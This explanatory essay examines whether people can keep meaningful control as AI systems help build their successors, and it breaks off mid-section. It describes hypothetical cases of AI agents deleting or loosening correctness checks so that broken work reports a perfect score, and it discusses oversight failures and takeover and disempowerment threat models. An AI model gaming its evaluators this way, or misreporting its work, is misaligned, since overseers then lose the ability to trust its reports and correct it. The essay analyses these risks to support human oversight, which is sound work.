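# Can human judgement stay in the loop as AI improves itself?

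## What does it mean for people to be in the loop?

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and compare results. People choose what to work on, judge the models' work and decide what goes into the next version. A *human in the loop* is someone whose decision a process like this needs before it can continue. Whoever makes these decisions steers the next generation of AI, so people's control over it depends on whether they can keep making them as the models improve.

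The phrase sounds like the name of one arrangement. It covers many, because a single round of AI development has several places where a person might stand. Suppose a company wants its next model to cost less to train. One round goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a goal. Somebody decides that training cost matters more this month than, say, skill at mathematics.
2. Propose a change. An engineer suggests rewriting part of the training code, or an agent does (an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal by using tools).
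3. Run the experiment. The old code and the new code each train a small model. A person may start the run and watch it, or may be asleep.
4. Evaluate the result. A timer gives the speed, and a set of checks shows whether the new code still computes the right thing. A person may study the numbers, or may have written the checks months ago and never looked since.
5. Approve the change. A person, or a rule that a person once wrote, lets the new code into the company's codebase.
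6. Train the next model. Somebody commits the money and the chips, and the model that comes out helps with the proposals in the next round.

Anthropic runs a small-scale version of the middle steps on every Claude model it releases. In the test, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. No human is needed during the repetitions, though Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success before they began.

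The last step feeds the second, so the cycle is a *feedback loop*, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. *Recursive self-improvement* is a feedback loop in which AI improves the process that produces AI, so that each generation helps build a better one. Under this definition, people can take part in every round. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that it has not reached that point. Much of the disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has "started" arises because people use different definitions.

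People are also part of a second loop, called *human-AI co-evolution*, in which people and AI systems change each other through repeated interaction. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea mainly for recommender systems, where users' choices become the data that shape the next suggestions. The same can happen in a laboratory. An engineer who has read a model's proposals every day for a year may come to judge proposals differently, and her verdicts may become training data for the next model.

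### Good's loop and Engelbart's

The history of both loops begins before there was much AI. The statistician I. J. Good had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

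In this argument, people design only the first such machine, and no later step needs them. Good called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People would then be outside the loop, relying on the machine's own advice to control it. Good thought that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. The explosion therefore has a demanding starting condition, because people must first lose their advantage in imagination. Sixty years later, an employee quoted by Anthropic described a similar division of labour, in which people have the ideas and the models implement and test them far faster than before.

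Douglas Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later became famous for the computer mouse. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as one system, and asked how to make the whole system better at solving problems. A new tool makes new methods possible, those methods require new skills, and people with those skills can see what the next tool should do. Engelbart wanted researchers to try this on themselves first, so that each result would help them reach the next one. He called this strategy bootstrapping, and in later work he described the co-evolution of human systems and tool systems. He also divided an organisation's activity into A, its ordinary work; B, improving how it does A; and C, improving how it does B.

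That last layer is the improvement of improvement, so Engelbart's loop is as recursive as Good's. But Good's loop needs people only for the first round, while Engelbart's always needs them because it works by augmenting people. Neither man had measurements, and neither argument settles what will happen. Good gives no reason why anyone must let the loop run unattended, and Engelbart gives no reason to expect a team that includes people to keep up with a machine that works without them.

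### In, on and out of the loop

The approval step, which new code must pass to enter the company's codebase, can work in three ways. With a human *in* the loop, the code enters only after an engineer approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the code enters automatically once it passes the checks, while an engineer watches and can halt the process or reverse a change. With people *out* of the loop, the code enters and nobody is in a position to intervene.

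The first two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an engineer falls ill or falls behind, an in-the-loop process stops, while an on-the-loop process continues without her. Keeping her in the loop is therefore safer against inattention but also much slower, which is why developers feel pressure to move to on-the-loop processes.

Whether people are in the loop also depends on which loop is meant, since one loop can sit inside another. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative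 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so they were in the outer loop but not the inner one, where one experiment leads to the next. The outer loop mattered because the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which no score inside the experiment could have revealed.

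### Scales for the machine's share

"In", "on" and "out of" the loop describe a person's position, but the same process can also be described by how much of the work the AI does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The list is modelled on a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own work, calling the steps AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a newspaper report on that exercise, describes the top step as a system that finds a problem, works out what to do, and builds, tests and deploys a solution, all without people.

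| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Adds nothing | An engineer writes training code by hand |
| AL1 | Is occasionally convenient, without changing how the work goes or who does it | A researcher has a chatbot polish the write-up of an experiment |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of a task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | An engineer asks a chatbot for a short piece of code and pastes it into her own file |
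| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes several files for a new experiment, and the engineer corrects it as it goes and fits them together |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects course and approves | An engineer points Claude at a fault that is crashing tens of thousands of training jobs; in about two hours it isolates the cause and confirms a fix |
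| AL5 | Works autonomously from end to end | A system notices such a fault itself, then repairs it and deploys the repair |

The AL4 case comes from Anthropic's account of its own work, but neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI rated that job. Its placement is approximate, as placements usually are, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Epoch AI's level 5 allows "little or no human involvement", whereas Anthropic reserves AL5 for work with no human in the loop, so a job that somebody glances at before release could be a 5 for Epoch AI and a 4 for Anthropic. According to Mint, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none of the measured work at AL5.

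A bigger limitation is that the levels mostly measure how much of the work the machine does, not how well people do their part. At AL4 a person "approves outputs", which could mean studying them carefully for an afternoon or just clicking a button.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classifies their methods along two axes. The first is what the method improves. This may be the system's behaviour in use, as when a model revises its own draft; the model itself, through training on data or rewards it generated; the evaluator, which decides whether one version is better than another; or the research process, as when a system forms and tests hypotheses. The second axis is how far the loop is closed, defined by who validates the improvement. At one end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, an automatic signal, such as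 a test result, drives the process while people audit outcomes and control deployment. At the other end, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements.

Chen and colleagues call the middle position human-on-the-loop, although a person who controls deployment is in the loop for that one decision. Such mixed arrangements are normal, so it makes more sense to ask about each step than about the process as a whole. Nearly all the surveyed work falls in the middle. That is mildly reassuring about published research but less informative about the leading companies, because the survey covers only what they choose to publish about their internal practice.

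### Why changing the evaluator is different

Of the four things a system might improve, only the evaluator determines what counts as an improvement. In the training-cost example, the evaluator is the timer plus the correctness checks. If an agent rewrites the checks instead of the training code being tested, it changes what "better" means.

Suppose a self-improvement process keeps a new version of an AI system only when it scores higher than the old one. If the evaluator stays fixed, each version kept scores higher than every earlier one. The test may be flawed, but it has the same flaw throughout, and a person can look for it. If the system also changes the evaluator, every round can still record an improvement, but different rounds use different tests, so version 50 may score worse than version 1 on the test that people originally wrote.

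This can happen in fewer than fifty rounds and without bad intent. Suppose the first version takes 100 minutes and passes all twenty checks. An agent decides that the check for a rare kind of input is redundant and deletes it. The next version is broken because it skips the calculation for that input. But it takes 80 minutes and passes all nineteen remaining checks, so the log shows faster code with a perfect score.

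Chen and colleagues' main distinction is whether a system improves against a fixed, outside evaluator. They call improvement of that kind bounded self-refinement. They call it open-ended recursive self-improvement when the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed outside anchor, and they consider the safety stakes highest in closed loops of this second kind. There is fairly good evidence that outside anchors matter. Earlier work they review found that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and can make their answers worse by trying. Almost every newer self-correcting system in the survey checks itself against something external, such as the result of running the code.

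Still, developers can't keep using the same evaluator forever, because a test that every model passes can't show which one is better. By Anthropic's account, scores on SWE-bench, a standard test in which models repair real bugs in real software, rose from the low single digits to near-perfect in two years. Improving evaluators is ordinary research, and 318 of the papers in the survey are about it. The important thing is who checks the new evaluator and what they check it against. For instance, a developer can compare an AI judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same cases before relying on the judge. The evaluator is then still tied, indirectly, to a standard outside the loop, as long as the human verdicts are good.

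A sound evaluator also doesn't settle whether the goal was worth having. For example, a perfect test of training speed can't show whether a company should have worked on something else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own scheme, where both axes take the objective as given.

### Presence, understanding and authority

Even at a single step, with the goal and the evaluator settled, "a person is in the loop" can mean that the person is present, understands what is going on, or has the power to stop it. These often don't go together, though people tend to assume they do.

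*When AI builds itself* quotes an anonymous Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." On those days, the employee was present, and presumably able to halt the work, without understanding it. One person's remark doesn't show how common this is.

People can also understand a company's AI development without having authority over it. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that make them, examined how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Under the publication terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. These rights cover the report, but seeing a company's internal evidence gives an assessor no power over the company's next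 training run.

A person can also be present without being able to judge or stop what the AI is doing. Imagine an engineer on the night shift, logged as the supervisor of several hundred agents that are adjusting a training run. Her screen shows summaries written by another model. One reads "improved stability, all checks passed", and she cannot tell whether the agents fixed a fault or loosened the check that was reporting it. She is uneasy, but all she can do is leave a comment. Changes take effect ten minutes after they appear on her screen, and the head of training, the only person who can pause the run, will not read her comment until morning. The company could truthfully tell an auditor that a person was watching all night. To intervene effectively, she would need both enough information to evaluate a change and the authority to stop it in time.

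## Why keep people in the loop?

A human supervisor who can judge a change and stop it in time costs money, makes the models wait and will sometimes be wrong. People who think she is worth it give four reasons. She can catch errors before the next model inherits them. She can supply goals that nobody could have written down beforehand. Institutions that depend on people like her have a reason to serve people. People and AI working together may also do research faster, and with a safer outcome, than AI alone. These reasons rest on different premises, although writers often treat them as one, and some weaken much sooner than others as AI improves.

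### Errors that the next model inherits

An AI model may write code, training data and tests for its successor, so a fault in one generation can carry over into every later one, whereas a bug in an ordinary program usually stays in that program. The case for human checking depends on three premises: harmful changes sometimes slip in, later models keep them, and people notice some that automatic checks miss.

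Small risks add up quickly under these conditions. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of picking up a harmful change that nobody notices. (The figure is invented, and the calculation assumes the risks are independent.) The chance that twenty generations in a row avoid such a change is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A developer who accepts a 2% risk at each generation therefore accepts a risk of about 33% over the whole run. If a check catches 80% of the harmful changes, the risk per generation falls to 0.4%, and the chance of twenty clean generations rises to 0.996²⁰, or about 92%.

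The argument so far supports checking, which a machine could do. The reason to involve people is that a machine checker may share the system's blind spots. Suppose the checker is a close relative of the model that made the change, and half of all harmful changes are of a kind that neither can detect. The checker still catches 80% of the other half, which is 40% overall, so the chance of twenty clean generations falls to 79%. More copies of the checker would barely help, because they would all miss the same half.

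| Arrangement | Harmful changes that get through, per generation | Chance of none in 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 2% | 67% |
| One check that catches 80% of everything | 0.4% | 92% |
| One check with shared blind spots | 1.2% | 79% |
| Any number of checks with the same blind spots | at least 1% | at most 82% |
| One check with shared blind spots, plus a person who catches half of everything | 0.6% | 89% |

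The person in the last row is a mediocre reviewer. She does worse than the model on the changes the model can see. She still adds more than any number of extra copies of the model would, because she makes different mistakes. She loses that advantage if she reads only a summary the model wrote. A model that another company trained on different data might also have the advantage, so the calculation supports independent checkers in general, rather than people in particular.

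Researchers at Meta used both sorts of machine checker when they had an AI agent build benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), one model, Muse Spark 1.1, built each benchmark, attempted it, graded the answers and judged the benchmark's quality. It still caught serious faults in its own work. One draft had leaked the answers into files that the test-takers could read, and another cited a book chapter when the saved file was a university homepage. The researchers also brought in models from NVIDIA and Anthropic that hadn't helped build the benchmarks, to check whether the tests were hard only for the models the agent had practised on.

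The premise that people notice what machines miss has some informal support. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) points to several new kinds of safety failure in leading models over the past two years, and doubts that anyone clearly foresaw them. He concludes that being in the loop seems essential to good judgement. He also worries that people will approve what they don't understand. Judges deciding on bail may already tend to defer to an opaque program that labels a defendant "high-risk". Conitzer expects pushing back to be even harder when a superhuman AI vouches for a more capable one. A reviewer who always agrees catches nothing, so the chance in the table drops from 89% back to 79%.

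### Goals that nobody can write down in advance

Suppose a company trains an AI Spanish tutor to raise its pupils' exam marks, and marks go up. Then a mother notices that her son, who is top of his class, can't order a coffee in Madrid. The tutor has met its objective, but the objective left out something that everyone wanted and nobody had thought to state. The mother could not have listed the omission beforehand, but she recognised it as soon as she saw the result.

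The argument generalises from cases like hers. People can't fully state what they want in advance, and a system that improves against a fixed statement of what they want will tend to neglect whatever it leaves out. People can often see what was left out afterwards, so somebody has to keep revising the statement while the system improves.

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to write such a statement, at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group was asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. Over two sessions the others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to understanding deeply how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity. One condition was that the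 AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer doesn't think it was a joke. He believes the answers differed because the members were picturing different futures. The group was small and sceptical, but its spreadsheet would make a poor objective for a system that nobody could later correct.

Even a good objective can go out of date. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that releasing an AI system changes the world it learned from, because people and other systems react to it. They want designers to build human agency into the system's structure from the start. On their view, if a company consulted people only once, before training, its product would then change the world they had been consulted about.

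### Institutions that need people

In *Keep humans in the loop*, McKernon and Shovelain use "loop" much more broadly, for any system that people live by, including markets, governments and technological development. They ask why such systems don't go wrong more often. One way they can go wrong is through a *coordination failure*, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everybody ends up worse off. For example, countries may cut taxes to attract rich residents and businesses until all of them have lower rates than they want.

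The essay argues that these systems are full of people who care somewhat about those they deal with and have some influence over what happens. A worker may object to something dangerous, and a manager may listen. Replacing these people with machines that lack their concern or influence removes that restraint. The essay's most serious example is military robots, because an army that uses them depends less on soldiers' willingness to take part.

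This leads to advice about which jobs to automate last. In a network where each person is a dot and each working relationship is a line, a dot with only one line, such as a data-entry clerk, is a fairly safe place to begin because little human contact is lost. The last job to automate is one that joins parts of the network with no other connection. In an AI company, that might be a release manager who hears from testers, security staff and customers, and carries objections between them. If a company does automate such a job, McKernon and Shovelain advise it to connect the people on either side directly, much as a shopper at a self-checkout can still call an assistant. A reader who has written about bureaucracy added that it is often better to ask which *tasks* to automate than which roles, since people use discretion in ways no job description covers.

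The essay offers examples rather than measurements. Institutions full of people have done terrible things, but the essay claims only that people limit the worst outcomes. Its advice is also awkward for a company in a hurry, because work often queues up in connecting roles, making them the ones the company most wants to automate.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger argument that doesn't rely on anyone's goodwill. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP. The paper's closest historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which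 need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

If AI replaces human work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence. AI may also act on existing harmful incentives more effectively than people did. The damage then spreads, because a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying the state. Eventually people can't control resources or affect outcomes, even though no AI rebelled and each one did roughly what its owner asked.

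In AI development, people get leverage from being needed. In 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Conitzer recounts that the post went viral. A company that depends on its researchers has to worry that others will follow. If AI agents did the research, Coxon could still have embarrassed the company, but his leaving would not have slowed it down. By the same reasoning, a law could require a person to sign off on every new model and still give that person very little power. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight but expect it to serve mostly as a stopgap. The more such a rule cuts into profits, the more reason companies have to get around it, and countries that adopt it alone may fall behind.

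*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reasonably questions the assumption in such scenarios that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People who lose their wages buy less, which could leave companies with less to spend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI-run businesses could increasingly serve one another instead. Nobody has evidence about which would happen. The claim that people lose bargaining power when others need them less is much more plausible than the claim that this ends in catastrophe, and only the first is needed to justify keeping people in important roles.

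### Joint research as the faster and safer route

The arguments so far treat human involvement as a drawback worth accepting. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, think it could be an advantage. They propose *co-improvement*, which means building AI that does AI research with people so that both improve. They contrast this with building AI that removes people from research as quickly as possible.

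The argument for speed is that people and AI are currently good at different things, so a team can do research that neither could do alone. AI isn't yet ready to improve itself unaided. Models became good at coding after companies put great effort into it, so similar effort might make them good research partners. The argument for safety is that people who take part at every step have more chances to steer the research. An autonomous system might pursue a definition of "solving AI" that leaves out human needs.

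Weston and Foerster list the research activities they want people and AI to share:

| Activity | What people and AI would do together |
|---|---|
| Finding problems | Set goals, identify current failures, suggest unexplored directions |
| Building benchmarks | Decide what a test should measure, then build and refine it |
| Generating ideas | Look for new algorithms, model designs and training data |
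| Designing experiments | Plan the procedure and the comparisons |
| Running experiments | Write the code and carry out the steps |
| Analysing errors | Study failures, both in bulk and one by one |
| Safety and alignment | Develop and test safety methods, and the values a model should follow |
| Infrastructure | Design the computing systems and make results reproducible |
| Real-world use | Put research into practice and see what further research it calls for |
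| Communication | Draft papers and check that they are clear and correct |
| Group research | Combine many people's views, organise debate and look for consensus |
| Mutual improvement | Use all of this to increase the abilities of both people and AI |

This requires much more than human approval at the end. People would even help run the experiments. Agents can already do that without them, but someone who did part of the work is more likely to understand the rest. The list doesn't specify who decides when the person and the AI disagree.

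Weston and Foerster's position paper had no experiments, but Weston's group has since run a first test, the benchmark-building project in which Muse Spark checked its own work. Li and colleagues had the agent work alone, with a one-sentence instruction, or with a detailed specification and a set of sources that a person had chosen. Lower scores on the resulting benchmarks are better, because they mean a harder test. One benchmark tested whether an AI can tell if a scientist's reply to a peer reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building it, scored 83.1 out of 100 on the version built from one sentence and 65.9 on the version built from detailed directions. It scored 98.0 on the benchmark that the agent devised entirely alone. The benchmarks also had to pass validity checks, so the agent couldn't succeed just by writing impossible questions.

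The gap is large, but the evidence for it is thin. The result without human help comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject. The detailed condition supplied sources as well as directions, so either could explain the improvement. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that others had tried and abandoned, detailed directions lowered Claude's score only from 90.7 to 84.4. The experiment compared the quality of the benchmarks and provides little evidence about speed, which matters most when rivals skip human review. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

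The most useful finding may be that the one-sentence instruction had little effect. On the peer-review benchmark, it lowered Muse Spark's own score from 90 to 84.4, while detailed directions lowered it to 43.5. As agents take over more of a task, people tend to move from close direction to short, high-level requests, which contribute least if this result holds more widely.

### The case for full automation

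Others are trying to automate the whole research process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. Foerster contributed to it too. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned.

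The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main conference, and the team judged that none of its own papers met the main conference's standard. The team puts more weight on the trend that the papers got better with each newer generation of underlying models. Models have improved a good deal since Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the code for these papers. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues answer that the same papers would have appeared anyway, among others and at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones, as people did in this experiment.

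**People make mistakes.** The same project supports this objection by comparing human and automated reviewers. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. If one committee's decisions count as correct, the other's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on papers it should accept and on papers it should reject) was 66%. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer also reached 66%, measured against another conference's real decisions in 2025, so people seem to have no advantage.

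But the human committees accepted 17% of the papers they should have rejected, while the automated reviewer accepted 52% and made up for it by rejecting fewer good papers. In a self-improvement loop, wrongly rejecting a change wastes time, while wrongly accepting one passes a fault to the next generation, so the human pattern is safer. This is only a partial reply, because the committees and the automated reviewer judged different papers, and a developer could make the automated reviewer stricter.

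Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, see a deeper problem with human judgement. If experts rate an agent's ideas before anyone tries them, the agent can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton, both leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), want agents to learn from consequences instead. To improve a cake recipe, an agent should find out whether people enjoyed the cake rather than ask an expert to judge the recipe. AlphaProof, a mathematics program, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by testing its attempts in a formal proving system. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, now trains agents with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company.

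The best reply is Silver and Sutton's own proposal, which still gives people a role. A user sets a goal such as "improve my fitness", and the system chooses measurements such as heart rate and sleep, then corrects that choice over time according to how satisfied the user is. People stop predicting which ideas will work, but they still choose the goal and judge the results. This division of labour is good when mistakes do little harm, as with a bad cake, but a model with a hidden fault may do a lot of harm before anyone is dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton accept that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

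**People are slow.** *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says fully autonomous self-improvement could bring the most dramatic gains, possibly faster than exponential growth. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, writes about parents losing children to leukaemia. He believes superintelligence could cure all diseases. If he is right, delaying it would mean more deaths. He also thinks self-improving AI can help find and repair dangerous flaws in other models, and that it is inevitable, so people who care about safety should help build it.

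Even if self-improving AI is coming anyway, its builders can still choose to have people approve each step. Human review often isn't the slowest step. As Silver and Sutton point out, a new drug needs years of trials however quickly an AI designs it. A week of review at the start therefore adds little delay. This argument is weaker inside a software company, where an experiment may take minutes and human review is the slowest step. There, the most plausible compromise is to review carefully whatever the next model will inherit and let the rest run.

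**Human values are flawed.** Silver and Sutton observe that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits. Today's assumptions may look just as bad later. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed a type of neural network widely used in speech recognition and translation, goes further in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017). He predicts that AIs with their own goals will spread across the galaxy without people playing a significant role. "But that's OK," he writes, because human civilisation is only one step in the universe's move towards greater complexity.

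People can accept that human values are flawed and still want to keep revising those values themselves. McKernon and Shovelain note that people have generally widened their circle of moral concern. They did so by arguing with one another and living with the results, which can't continue if a machine locks in today's values or substitutes its own. Schmidhuber's preference for complexity is also a human value judgement, so anyone who hands over the future because of it is relying on human judgement while giving up the chance to reconsider.

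### After AI surpasses people

Weston and Foerster expect AI to eventually surpass people at every task by a large margin. They also expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. These expectations seem to conflict with their wish for a world in which people are "always a necessary" part of all decision-making.

People probably won't always be necessary, if "necessary" means that research goes worse without them. They wouldn't become useless as soon as AI overtook them, since the mediocre reviewer in the table was worse than the machine at most of the job and still helped. Methods such as debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, may extend the period in which people are useful, but a judge helps only while she can follow the work. Conitzer compares the position people may end up in to that of a dog whose owner is deciding whether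 to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it has nothing useful to contribute about the move.

"Necessary" could also mean that people *ought* to keep deciding even if they aren't the better researchers, just as a patient can refuse an operation without knowing more medicine than the surgeon. Weston and Foerster's argument about faster research can't support this claim. It needs the arguments about goals and institutions, and both have difficulties. People have to understand roughly what they are deciding, as the patient has to understand roughly what she is refusing. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could easily lose the right to decide once nobody needs them.

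So the case for co-improvement is mainly about the transition, which matters because it may be the last time people can correct the result. Conitzer makes this point about alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. He favors getting help from AI, but says that if people hand the work over completely, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do, and they have to get it right without much idea of what they are preparing for. Weston and Foerster's proposal would give people more practice and more chances to notice mistakes before that point. They don't explain what would keep people necessary afterwards, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing people from gradually losing their influence.

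## How much of AI development do people still do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their own research AI does. The companies are measuring themselves, often using one of their own models to count, so the method behind each figure matters.

### Code and tasks

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share of lines, because the tracing has gaps and automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

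The figure overstates Claude's share of the work, though. Suppose a hypothetical project takes 100 hours, of which 30 go on writing code and 70 on deciding what to try, waiting for results and working out what they mean. If Claude writes 80% of the code instantly, the project still takes 76 hours, which makes it only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

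Anthropic also measures how often Claude finishes what an engineer asks for. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success only if Claude clearly did the job without needing any correction. But a mistake that neither the engineer nor the judge noticed could still pass as a success. The rate can also rise because engineers learn which jobs to give Claude.

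OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. However, hours are a poor measure of output, because time an agent spends on a dead end counts the same as time it spends solving the problem.

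People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI therefore counts as successes many tasks that Anthropic would count as failures, so the two companies' success rates aren't comparable. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

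### The quarter that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the share of its research that Claude "leads" (AL4 on Epoch AI's scale) had grown from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Mint reported that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so in roughly two-thirds of it Claude was still a collaborator under close direction (AL3).

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and has acknowledged that its own models rated the work. Claude was in effect judging its own contribution, and might give itself too much credit or too little. People could check this by rating a random sample of the same work. The records may be a bigger problem, because they tend to miss the kind of work that people still do most. Two researchers who decide over lunch to drop a project may leave no written trace, while an agent's work leaves long logs.

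Neither problem easily explains a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, though the scale's steps might explain some of it. If Claude was just short of leading many kinds of task in February, a modest improvement would have been enough for it to start leading all of them at once. Leading 26% of the work also needn't mean having 26% of the control, since a research director may do a tiny fraction of her department's work and still decide what all of it is for.

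### An outside check on the pace

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

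METR gave both numbers wide margins of error, and said the true speed-up could be nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index may also exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check.

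Employees gave much higher numbers. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude let them produce about four times as much. In informal Slack polls in October, people who used the best internal model put the figure at about twelve times. METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up is not the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, objecting to the sample size and the framing of the questions. The gap between twelve and two could also be real, since somebody who writes code twelve times as fast may still wait a week for a training run.

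Anyone outside Anthropic must take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public can't check the 80% figure.

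An earlier episode shows why outside checks are useful. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less certain, giving a central estimate just under two and saying a higher factor was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

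Anthropic's staff told METR that research still advances mainly with AI as an assistant, so a doubled pace doesn't mean that AI has replaced half the researchers. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon matter more, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

### Choosing the next step

If people's remaining advantage is judgement, the most relevant experiment is one that Anthropic ran on judgement itself. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as why a training run kept crashing. The experiment had four steps:

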